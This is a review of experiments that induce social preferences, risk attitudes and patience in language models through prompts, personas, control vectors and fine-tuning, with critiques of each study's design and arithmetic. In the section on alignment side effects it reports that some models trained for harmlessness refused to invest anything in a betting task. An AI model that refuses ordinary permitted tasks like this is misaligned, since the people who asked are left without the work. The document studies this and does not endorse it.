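The simplest way to induce a social preference in a language model is to state it in the prompt. John Horton tried this on several versions of GPT-3 in 2023, in the first draft of what is now the study by Horton and colleagues. *The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025), which built on his method, reports that only the newer versions changed their choices when the stated preference changed.

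For the 2026 version, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek one of three sentences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". The second sentence describes what economists call a preference for efficiency. With each sentence, each model played six dictator games 100 times at temperature 1.

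In these games the dictator picks one of two fixed divisions instead of naming a share. The games come from *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* by Charness and Rabin (2002), who thought that the usual games mixed up people's motives. A responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game both narrows the payoff gap and punishes a stingy proposer, so either motive could explain the refusal. In the dictator games the other player has done nothing to deserve punishment, so only the payoffs matter.

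The table lists the other player's payoff first and the chooser's second. It also shows the choice that each sentence calls for if "fairness" means the smallest gap between the two payoffs, as Horton and colleagues assume.

| Game | Left | Right | Fairness | Total payoff | Own payoff | People who chose Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barc2 | 400, 400 | 750, 375 | Left | Right | Left | 52% |
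| Barc8 | 300, 600 | 700, 500 | Right | Right | Left | 67% |
| Berk15 | 200, 700 | 600, 600 | Right | Right | Left | 27% |
| Berk23 | 800, 200 | 0, 0 | Right | Left | Left | 100% |
| Berk26 | 0, 800 | 400, 400 | Right | tie | Left | 78% |
| Berk29 | 400, 400 | 750, 400 | Left | Right | tie | 31% |

The human figures are Charness and Rabin's. Horton and colleagues give 68% for Berk29, apparently because they copied the share for the other option.

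### Telling fairness from efficiency

The six games together are a decent test of discriminant validity, but no single game would be enough. In Barc8, for example, the chooser can keep 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and give the other player 700. A selfish chooser keeps the 600. Fairness and efficiency both favour the second division, because it narrows the gap between the players from 300 to 200 and raises the total from 900 to 1,200. A model that took both the fairness and efficiency prompts to mean "be generous" would therefore make the expected choice under either one.

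Barc2 and Berk29 set fairness against efficiency, but the fair choice doesn't lower the chooser's payoff in either game, so a self-interested model could pass the fairness test there too. Only Berk23 separates fairness from both efficiency and self-interest. In that game, a player who cares about the total or their own payoff takes 200 and lets the other player have 800, while one who cares only about the gap between payoffs leaves both with nothing.

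Without any of the sentences, Llama 3 leaned towards selfish choices and the other three models towards the larger total. With them, all four followed the table with only a few failures. When told to care only about the total, GPT-4o chose the larger total in every run of the five games where the totals differ. In Berk26, where both divisions add up to 800, it chose the equal one every time. The instruction gives no reason to prefer the equal division, so GPT-4o evidently kept some preference for equality.

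The failures that Horton and colleagues single out are in Berk23, where Llama 3 and DeepSeek did not choose zero for both players when told to care only about fairness. That may not be a mistake, because people often take fairness to mean looking after whoever has least, and the models may have done the same. None of Charness and Rabin's 36 subjects chose zero for both either. A chooser who wants only to raise the lower of the two payoffs agrees with the fairness column in Barc2, Barc8, Berk15 and Berk26, is indifferent in Berk29, and disagrees in Berk23, where the lower payoff is 200 in one option and zero in the other. Charness and Rabin found that a concern for the worst-off and for the total was consistent with 97% of their subjects' choices in the dictator games, compared with 75% for a dislike of unequal payoffs.

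The answer key isn't inequity aversion in Fehr and Schmidt's sense either. Their chooser weighs the gap against their own payoff, whereas the word "only" removes the payoff from consideration. In Barc8 their formula values Left at 600 − 300β and Right at 500 − 200α, with α for envy and β for guilt. Right is better if

300β − 200α > 100.

Since their β is at most α and below 1, the left side is always less than 100, so a chooser in their model never takes Right. Horton and colleagues, however, expect the agent they call inequity-averse to choose Right. In Berk23, the same formula gives 200 − 600α for Left and zero for Right, so Right, which pays both players zero, is the better choice only when α is above one third.

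The other two sentences fit their theories much better. Charness and Rabin write a player's utility as a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs. Leaving aside any wish to punish, a self-interested player puts zero weight on the other player's payoff, and a player who cares about efficiency puts a weight of one half on each. "You only care about your own payoff" and the sentence about the total therefore each describe one exact preference. "Fairness between players" could describe several preferences, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the model should use.

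### Characters instead of objectives

Horton's sentences state what to maximise, so a model can follow them by doing arithmetic. Phelps and Russell tested whether GPT-3.5 could work out how a character would play from a description that never mentions payoffs. They wrote three descriptions for each of five roles: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish and control. One altruistic character was "a selfless philanthropist", and one competitive character was "a ruthless equities trader". The control prompts were either neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or blank.

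They combined each of the 15 descriptions with 30 random sets of details that should not matter, such as capitalization and the names and order of the options. The resulting 450 simulated participants each played the dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other earned nothing. The partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. One version of tit for tat opened by cooperating and the other by defecting.

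With four partners, three repetitions, three versions of GPT-3.5 and two temperatures, each participant played 72 prisoner's dilemmas, or 32,400 in all. That is the total Phelps and Russell report, and the 7,865 valid dictator games come on top of it. The average rates of cooperation and giving were these:

| Role | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | 0.62 | 0.38 |
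| Control | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Selfish | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Competitive | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The order is sensible and the same in both games. GPT-3.5 has long been superseded, so the levels have little bearing on current models. The levels also exclude games that the model refused to play or answered invalidly, which were about 14% of the dilemmas for competitive players and 4% for cooperative ones.

Phelps and Russell tested ten hypotheses, and the data clearly supported three. Cooperative roles were more generous than competitive and selfish ones, players cooperated more in the repeated game than in the one-shot game, and cooperative players responded to whether their partner opened with cooperation. The data partly supported four other hypotheses and did not support the remaining three. Most of the predictions that fell short concerned exact levels or differences between similar roles. In the dictator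 game, altruistic players did not give significantly more than cooperative ones. Competitive players were the least cooperative, although selfish players had been predicted to be. Altruistic players kept cooperating at a high rate with a partner who defected only in the newest version of the model, and the data did not support the hypothesis that all three versions would behave alike.

One of the failed hypotheses, that selfish players would cooperate as little as possible with every partner, seems wrong in theory. Against a tit-for-tat partner who opens by cooperating, a player who always defects earns $7 in the first round and $3 in each of the next five, for a total of $22. A player who cooperates for five rounds and defects in the sixth earns $32. A clever selfish player should therefore cooperate most of the time with that partner, so GPT-3.5's cooperation rate of 0.41 doesn't show that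 it misunderstood selfishness. Phelps and Russell had conjectured that selfish players would cooperate to exploit their partners' trust, but they left this out of the hypothesis they tested.

The dictator game has a different complication. Its instructions told every player, including the philanthropists, that the object was to earn money for themselves. Selfish and competitive players both gave almost nothing, as they should, so the game can't be used to tell the two roles apart. Berk29 could be, because a selfish player gets 400 either way and has no reason to prefer either option, while a competitive player should choose Left to stop the other player from getting 750.

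### Writing a number into the prompt

None of these prompts specifies how much the player should care about the other. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a scale that does. Social Value Orientation, or SVO, is a psychological measure of how much weight people give to other people's outcomes. It consists of six choices, each among nine ways of dividing points between oneself and another person. If s is the average number of points for oneself and o the average for the other, the score is an angle:

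SVO = arctan((o − 50) / (s − 50)).

People who score between −12.04° and 22.45° are classed as individualists, and those between 22.45° and 57.15° as cooperative. Lower scores are competitive and higher scores altruistic. Someone who always takes the most points for themselves, and breaks ties in the other person's favour, averages 92.5 points for themselves and 55.8 for the other person, which gives a score of 8°. Someone who always chooses the smallest gap between the two scores 37°. Both are among the three most common scores in the human sample that Saponara and colleagues used. Someone who always chooses the largest total scores 41° or 49°, depending on how they break a tie in the first item. This is also in the cooperative band, so the label "cooperative" alone doesn't specify whether a model should minimise the gap or maximise the total.

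The prompt lists six choices that a real participant made, attributes them to the model, and adds, "These choices reflect your preferences and you must act accordingly during other tasks." It then states the target angle and label. In an alternative version, which Saponara and colleagues call unblinded, the model is told to act as an expert and predict what a participant with those answers would do. They used 56 human profiles and eight models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, all with reasoning turned off.

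The test was a sequential social dilemma, the Centipede Game. Two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, a player can either pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the rest to the other player. If nobody has taken after six turns, each player gets nothing in the zero-end version of the game and 140 points in the fair-end version. If both players were selfish and reasoned backwards from the end, the first player would end the game on the first turn in either version, taking 30 points and leaving 10 for the other.

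Saponara and colleagues fitted a curve for each turn that relates the score in the prompt to the probability of taking, with all the models pooled. At the two common human scores, the curves give these probabilities:

| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
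| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

A more prosocial profile makes taking less likely everywhere except at the last turn of the zero-end game, where the player can take 180 and leave 60, or pass and leave both players with nothing. The choice is like Berk23, except that the chooser is now the one who comes out ahead. A player who cared only about minimising the gap between payoffs would pass. The models mostly take, and slightly more often with a high SVO score, so they seem to treat a high score as concern for the other player's welfare rather than a preference for equality. That is surely the right reading of a measure of how much one values other people's outcomes.

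The effect is therefore in the right direction, even in a game quite unlike the six choices in the prompt. To test the size of the effect, Saponara and colleagues weighted the 56 profiles by how common they are among people and compared the models' probabilities of taking with those of human players. The average error fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game. But even with the profiles, six of the eight models in the zero-end game and three in the fair-end game match human play less closely than a player who tosses a coin at every turn.

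Averaging over profiles can also hide errors, because a model that makes individualists too greedy and cooperators too generous might still get the overall rate right. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the fair-end game, but it had less than a 23% chance of passing the game's comprehension questions. Since it can't reliably read off the payoffs, its close match is poor evidence that it turned a preference into a strategy.

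The models' own SVO, measured without a profile in the prompt, was not stable. It tended to be higher when the model predicted a participant's choices than when it chose for itself, and this change alone moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered the score on average, though it raised GPT-5.4's. These default scores also did not predict how the models played the Centipede Game by default. Saponara and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for simulating people without having a stable social preference, as long as it can translate a given profile into choices. That seems right. A manipulation check would give the model with a profile new allocation problems, with the options in both orders, and compute the SVO angle from its answers.

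### Personas that name no preference

Many researchers try to induce a preference indirectly, by giving the model a biography. Ma, in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), tested this approach in dictator games on ten models, including GPT-4o and four families of open models, with 10,000 trials each. The prompt for each trial gave a random age, income, occupation and other details, along with one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, but did not specify how generous such a person would be.

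In a review of human experiments that Ma cites, 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half, 5% gave everything, and the rest were spread across other amounts. Most of the models gave either nothing or half. The personas changed how much the models gave, but in no consistent direction. A higher household income made Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 more generous and Phi 3 and Qwen 2.5 less so. Gemma 2 27B and the largest Llama 3.1 matched the human pattern on all four personality dimensions, while GPT-4o's giving did not change with any of them.

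Some of the smaller models could not do the arithmetic. Ma checked whether the final payoffs that a model reported were consistent with the transfer it had made. The payoffs were consistent in 96% of trials for Llama 3.1 70B and in 5% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Cook and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 synthetic personas modelled on the US population and about 25,000 answers per model. The persona in the prompt explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% for each of the other six models. Gemma 3 offers nothing by default. It offered more with a persona, but the increase was smaller when the persona had studied business, education or a science. Moving the persona description between the system message and the user message also changed its average offer by about 18% of the pot. The persona is the same in either position, so this part of the effect can hardly be a preference.

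In the other models, the persona changed the explanation more than the offer. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and cited her professional regard for fairness and balance. A researcher who read only the justifications would think the persona had worked.

These results rule out using such personas to produce a particular degree of fairness. But it would be harsh to call all of this a failure to induce a preference, because a biography doesn't specify one. For example, there is no agreed prediction of how much of $510 a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia, would give away.

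### Control vectors and fine-tuning

One way to keep the researcher's hopes out of the test prompt is to change the model instead. Cook and colleagues did this with control vectors. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, for instance "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the model's internal activations for both. The difference Δ between them is the control vector. If gₖ₋₁ is the output of one step of the network and fₖ is the next step, the steered model computes

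gₖ = fₖ(gₖ₋₁ + sΔ).

A positive s pushes the model towards self-interest and a negative s towards fairness.

All the pairs described a currency trade with the same payoffs as the dictator game. The vector had only slight effects in the trade, but it shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero when applied in one direction and towards half in the other. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits. This transfer between descriptions is encouraging because it means the vector must capture more than the stock answer to a question about sharing a pot.

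Cook and colleagues describe personas as the weaker method, but their comparison is uneven because the personas were biographies, while the vectors came from prompts that name the preference outright. The obvious control is to put "You are a fair and equitable agent" into the dictator game as an ordinary instruction and see whether the vector does any better. It is also unclear what the vector represents, since its two ends differ both in fairness and in how strongly they suggest calculation and optimising. The dictator game also can't distinguish fairness from generosity, because every gift up to half of the pot narrows the gap between the two players' payoffs. Running the steered models on Barc2 and Berk23 would help separate the two motives.

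Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned a model on example answers they generated from utility functions. One function depends only on the agent's own payoff. The other also gives weight to what the agent would earn if the other player acted the same way, a Kantian idea. Small sets of examples moved the model's choices towards those of an agent with the corresponding utility function.

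This approach is appealing because a utility function requires the researcher to specify how much weight each motive gets. In the prisoner's dilemma from Phelps and Russell, let κ be the weight on the Kantian part and 1 − κ the weight on the actual payoff. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 7(1 − κ) + 3κ, so the agent cooperates if κ is above 0.5. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 5κ and defecting 3, so the agent cooperates only if κ is above 0.6. An agent with κ = 0.55 should therefore cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Researchers can test whether a model trained on examples from that agent does the same in games it has not seen, without having to agree on what "cooperative" means.

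### Direction and amount

Instructions induce self-interest most convincingly. Models follow the instruction about their own payoff in games where it conflicts with both fairness and efficiency, and the correct amount to give is known to be zero. Instructions about efficiency work nearly as well. GPT-4o gave exactly the right amount wherever the options had different total payoffs, although the evidence comes from a few games with easy sums and from models that are no longer current.

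It is harder to conclude that prompts induce a preference for fairness. Instructions to be fair reliably move models towards more equal divisions, but in most of the games a concern for the worst-off would produce the same choices as inequity aversion. In the one game where the two motives lead to different choices, Llama 3 and DeepSeek chose as if they were concerned for the worst-off. Telling a model to be fair makes it behave more fairly in some everyday sense, but doesn't give it inequity aversion of any particular strength, because the word "fair" doesn't specify one.

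A prompt could specify how much a model should dislike falling behind, for example by telling it that each dollar it falls behind is as bad as losing 30 cents, or 40 cents, and leaving the arithmetic to the model. With 30 cents, the model should take 200 in Berk23 and refuse ultimatum offers below about 19% of the sum. With 40 cents, it should choose zero for both players in Berk23 and refuse offers below about 22%. A model that switched in Berk23 and raised its ultimatum threshold by those three or four percentage points would have responded by the right amount as well as in the right direction.

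## Prompts and training for risk aversion and patience

Economists measure risk aversion and patience on numerical scales, so attempts to induce either one can be tested against three increasingly strict standards. The weakest requires behavior to shift in the right direction, so that a model told to be cautious takes fewer gambles. The second requires graded instructions to have effects in the right order, so that "strongly cautious" has more effect than "mildly cautious". The strictest requires behavior to match a numerical target. For example, a model set to a relative risk aversion of 0.5 should value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 5 tokens. Prompts almost always get the direction right and usually come close to the right order. Only training has hit a numerical target so far, and only within a single task.

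### Cautious and aggressive characters

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to assess clients. In one item, a contestant on a TV game show chooses among $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. The answers score 1 to 4 points in that order, and a higher total means more tolerance for risk.

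The models answered under neutral, cautious and aggressive prompts, each in five wordings. The cautious prompts described characters such as a retiree on a fixed income, and the aggressive ones described characters such as a venture capitalist. The average totals were these:

| Model | Cautious | Neutral | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
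| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 25.0 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 21.5 | 24.9 | 31.4 |

All six models shifted in the intended direction. The two "Instruct" models, which are trained to follow instructions, shifted much more than the versions without that training. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on how well a model plays an assigned role.

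Wang, Li and Chen describe the models as risk-neutral under the neutral prompts because most total scores fall in the questionnaire's "average" band. But that band describes the average client, who is not risk-neutral. On the game-show question, a risk-neutral respondent would choose the 5% chance of $100,000, which is worth $5,000 on average and earns that question's highest score.

The prompts also describe the characters' circumstances. One cautious prompt describes a parent saving for a child's college fund, with money that "absolutely must be there in 15 years". Someone in that position has good reason to avoid losses, even if they like taking risks elsewhere in their life. The prompt may therefore have changed what the model assumed the money was for.

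### Seven levels of instruction

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' risk aversion follows the order of the levels described in their prompts. Its seven system prompts (instructions that precede the user's question) range from −3, for absolute risk seeking, to +3, for an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty and avoiding risk". Levels −1 and +1 describe a mild preference, and level 0 describes none.

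Twelve models then answered about 350 multiple-choice questions. In one, a researcher can have $500 for certain, $400 for certain, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The certain $500 is the correct answer for a model that compares only expected values. A risk-averse model will also choose it, but a risk-loving model will choose the chance of $515. GPT-4.1 assigned each question the range of levels at which a model should still answer correctly. For this question, the range was −1 to +3.

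A model's propensity, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call such a tendency, is a single number θ on the same scale. For a question whose range runs from l to u and has half-width h, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)) / σ(ah)², where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The first factor falls towards zero when the model is too risk-seeking for the question, and the second when it is too cautious. Dividing by σ(ah)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the range and close to one half at either end. The number a determines how sharply the probability falls at the edges and is larger for narrow ranges. With the basic steepness set to 1, a model at level −2 should answer the funding question correctly about 17% of the time. The estimate of θ is the value that makes a model's whole set of right and wrong answers most probable.

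The table shows the estimates for five of the models. The last column is the correlation between the level in the prompt and the level measured.

| Model | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | No prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.13 | −1.90 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 2.09 | 2.22 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | −2.16 | −1.94 | −0.34 | −1.34 | 0.91 | 2.27 | 2.37 | −1.34 | 0.94 |
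| o1 | −1.37 | −2.42 | −0.16 | −1.34 | 2.22 | 2.47 | 3.25 | −1.34 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.27 | −0.90 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 2.82 | 3.03 | 3.30 | −2.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 4B Thinking | −1.35 | 3.64 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 | 1.40 | 3.63 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The correlation was at least 0.90 in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Qwen 3 4B Thinking, which came out as extremely risk-averse when told to have a strong preference for risk. Despite the high correlations, only three of the twelve models had all seven estimates in the right order, although some of the reversals were smaller than the margin of error.

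A high correlation is even weaker evidence that the levels are right. Llama 3.2 has a correlation of 0.95, yet it was moderately risk-averse when told to have no preference and close to neutral when told to seek risk absolutely. Without any prompt it was at −2.79, so the strongest instruction to seek risk made it far less risk-seeking than it was by default.

Some of the estimates are also unreliable. GPT-4o and o1 both get −1.34 at level 0 and without a prompt, and in each case the fitted curve explains the answers slightly worse than a simple baseline does. This evidence is too weak to call either model risk-seeking.

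Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also ran the experiment with a preference for red or blue objects. The correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99, as high as those for risk. These models seem unlikely to have had a disposition towards colours for the prompts to adjust, so it is more likely that most of them can follow a graded instruction about almost anything, at least when the instruction explains what each grade means.

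The prompts do explain this. At level +2, the model must choose the safer option unless the risky one has a very large advantage, such as more than 200% of the safe option's expected value. This rule is precise, but it does not match any single coefficient of risk aversion. For a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing, the rule puts the certainty equivalent at p/2 times the prize. With constant relative risk aversion r it would be p^(1/(1−r)) times the prize. The two agree for these values of r:

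| Chance of winning | Risk aversion r implied by the rule |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.87 |

A model that followed the level +2 prompt perfectly would therefore look almost risk-neutral on long shots and very cautious on near-certainties. The seven levels form a usable scale, but an economist could not convert a level into a value of r.

### Learning a risk attitude from examples

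A researcher can also show a model example choices and have it infer the risk attitude behind them. Wang, Li and Chen used a known utility function to generate choices between pairs of lotteries, put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt, and asked the model to follow the same risk attitude in a new choice. Adding more examples did not make the model match the utility function's choices better.

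Saponara and colleagues induced social preferences with profiles that also listed past choices, and these profiles did change the models' behaviour. But their prompts stated the resulting score and label as well, so the models did not have to infer the preferences from the choices. Inferring a degree of risk aversion from 40 noisy choices is a hard statistical problem, and the models given this task had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

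Training on the same kind of data worked much better. Wang, Li and Chen used two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to output the letter of the option that the utility function chose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make that letter more probable relative to the other one. The six targets were three degrees of constant relative risk aversion, two of constant absolute risk aversion (where the aversion to a given gamble does not depend on wealth), and prospect theory, which treats losses differently from gains. The table gives the share of new choices in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched its target. The target's choices include random noise, so no model could be expected to match all of them. The last column shows how well the true utility function does.

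| Target | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | True utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion of 1 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Relative risk aversion of 0.71 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Relative risk aversion of −5 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Absolute risk aversion of 0.1 | 73.0% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Absolute risk aversion of 2 | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

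Wang, Li and Chen conclude that prompts adjust risk attitudes qualitatively and that training can adjust them quantitatively. Their evidence about prompts is limited, since none of their prompts stated a number. The claim about training also needs qualifying, because choosers with a risk aversion of 0.71 and of 1 will agree about most pairs of lotteries. A model can therefore match 92% of one chooser's decisions without being closer to that chooser than to the other. Finding out which value a model has learned would require estimating r again from its choices after training. Wang, Li and Chen fitted utility functions to the untrained models in this way, but they scored the trained ones only by how many decisions matched.

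They repeated the 13-item questionnaire after DPO. The models trained towards −5, an extreme love of risk, scored between 28 and 31, higher than before training in every case. But someone with that utility function would take the 5% chance of $100,000 without hesitation and should score near the top on any item of that kind. Training towards 0.71 and towards 1 gave totals within about one point of each other. A sentence about a venture capitalist had a much larger effect on the questionnaire than training on thousands of lotteries did, although training produced the better match to a specified utility function on the lotteries.

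### Training towards a numerical target

Buchanan and Foster did estimate the parameter again. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, the weight on risk in their formula for a portfolio's value, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²). The targets were 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.0045.

The training data contained more than the right answers. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target β should favour option A,

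κ(V_A − V_B) = κ(Δμ − β*ΔR),

where β* is the target, Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ². They then adjusted the model's weights to bring the gap between its logits for "A" and "B" closer to this number. Take the choice between a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation and a 9% return with a 30% standard deviation. With β* = 0.0001, the riskier portfolio is worth 3.91 points more, and at a κ of 1 the model should choose it 98% of the time. With β* = 0.0045 it is worth only 0.15 points more, so the model should be nearly indifferent. A pair like this is very informative because the model has to learn how close the decision is, and a bare "A" or "B" would not reveal that.

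On new pairs of portfolios, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.004560. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but given its standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates. These misses are statistically clear but economically trivial, since in the example above they change the difference in value between the portfolios by 0.01 and 0.05 points of return. Buchanan and Foster have met the strictest standard within this task.

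However, both targets are well below the model's default β of about 0.009, so the experiment shows only that training can make this model less risk-averse by a chosen amount. Anyone who wants to make a model more cautious than it already is, as Forethought does, would need evidence that training can also increase risk aversion by a chosen amount.

Buchanan and Foster repeated their axiom tests after the fine-tuning. Reflexivity, the equal treatment of two identical portfolios, rose from 0.836 to 0.994 for the lower target and 0.987 for the higher one. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the lower target but fell to 0.800 for the higher one. The trained models respond far more sharply to value, which lowers this index even though a third, inferior option affects their choices less. Converted to points of return, the effect of that option shrank from about 4.2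 to about 0.1 for the lower target and 0.6 for the higher one.

Acquiring a clear preference did not by itself make the model coherent. An earlier version recovered both values of β almost exactly, but its independence scores were only 0.355 and 0.587, and its reflexivity for the lower target was 0.606. The later training objective added terms that directly penalised unequal treatment of identical portfolios, sensitivity to a third option, and preference cycles.

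The test portfolios were also quite similar to the training portfolios. The training data covered expected returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%, while the tests used returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The trained models were never given a lottery, a price list or a question about a certainty equivalent, although their utility function implies specific answers to such tasks. Suppose an investment returns 50% or nothing with equal probability. A chooser with a β of 0.0001 should value it the same as a sure return of 24.9%, and one with a β of 0.0045 the same as a sure 21.4%. With the model's default β, the figure would be about 16%. If the two trained models gave roughly the first two answers, that would be good evidence that they had acquired risk preferences and not just a way of scoring portfolios.

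Reasoning could also undo the training. The fine-tuned models, like the original, chose in a single token. When Buchanan and Foster let the untrained Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before choosing, its β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, a change almost as large as the distance between the two targets. Nobody knows yet whether a β set by training would hold if the model reasoned before choosing.

### Caution as a side effect of alignment

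Developers also change models' risk attitudes without meaning to. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. Models with better safety or ethics ratings tended to be more risk-averse.

To test whether making a model more ethical changes its risk-taking, the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral on data that promotes harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, then compared changes in ethics scores and risk-taking. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. Some models trained for all three qualities refused to invest anything.

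One task gives the model $10 and lets it bet any part of it. The model loses its stake with a probability of 67% and otherwise wins 2.5 times the stake. If the winnings come on top of the stake, the bet gains 15.5 cents per dollar on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet everything. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.5 and no other wealth would bet $1.29. Betting 8% less would correspond to a risk aversion of about 0.54, which is a small change, but alignment training can raise ethics scores by far more than 10%. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, though. If the winnings include the stake, the bet loses 17.5 cents per dollar on average, and even a risk-neutral model should bet nothing. A model that bets nothing may have read the task that way.

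The caution persisted when Ouyang and colleagues told the aligned models to be more risk-loving. This can be consistent with the questionnaire results, where models trained to follow instructions were the easiest to shift. An instruction to love risk may push every model in the same direction and still leave the aligned ones more cautious than the rest. If so, no wording has a fixed numerical effect, because the outcome depends on the model's initial risk aversion, which a developer can change with any update.

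Ouyang and colleagues also had models read companies' earnings-call transcripts and forecast the companies' investment. Light to moderate alignment sometimes improved the forecasts, while heavy alignment made them too low. They interpret the low forecasts as a harmful effect of risk aversion. But a forecast is a belief, and a risk-averse person has no reason to predict that other people will invest less than they will. The low forecasts suggest that the training changed something broader, perhaps a general tendency to give more guarded answers. This tendency would also reduce bets in the $10 task, so the smaller bets may not reflect a change in risk preference alone.

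### Prompts for patience

Research on inducing patience is less advanced. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between earlier and later rewards under prompts that favoured either the present or the future. They defined a model's Manipulability of Time Orientation as the change in its revealed time preference between the two kinds of prompt. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future.

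This measure tests only the direction of the change. Suppose one model chooses the later reward 80% of the time under the future-oriented prompt and 30% of the time under the other prompt, while a second model does so 55% and 5% of the time. Both change by 50 percentage points, but the first model is fairly patient and the second very impatient. The difference also doesn't show which prompt had the effect. Reporting the choices each model makes without any time-oriented prompt would solve both problems.

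A numerical target is harder to set for patience than for risk aversion, because the target depends on how the discounting works. A researcher might write in a prompt that $100 in a year is worth $90 today. A model can follow that instruction using either a constant discount factor or the hyperbolic formula of Ross and colleagues, but the two give different values for $100 in ten years. The researcher therefore has to specify the value at two or more delays, or state the formula.

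### Inferring patience from job offers

Cook and colleagues estimated patience from a more realistic decision, using John McCall's job-search model. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer per period. If she accepts a wage w, she keeps it for good. If she refuses, she receives an unemployment benefit b for that period and gets a new offer in the next. The more patient she is, the higher the wage she will wait for, so the lowest wage she accepts reveals her discount factor δ.

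A permanent wage w is worth w/(1 − δ) today. At the lowest acceptable wage w*, accepting must be exactly as good as waiting, which gives

w* − b = δ/(1 − δ) × E[max(w − w*, 0)].

The left side is what she loses this period by refusing w*. The right side is the expected gain from a better offer next period, multiplied by the value of receiving that gain in every later period. Suppose that all wages between 0 and 100 are equally likely and that there is no benefit. The expectation is then (100 − w*)²/200, and the lowest accepted wage implies the following discount factor:

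| Lowest wage accepted | Implied discount factor |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.88 |
| 70 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.99 |

Cook and colleagues inferred discount factors from models' decisions to accept or reject wage offers. They found these preferences more fragile than those in their dictator games, and the decisions were less often consistent with any single discount factor. For instance, a model that accepts a wage of 60 but refuses 65 has no consistent lowest acceptable wage, so no discount factor can explain both decisions.

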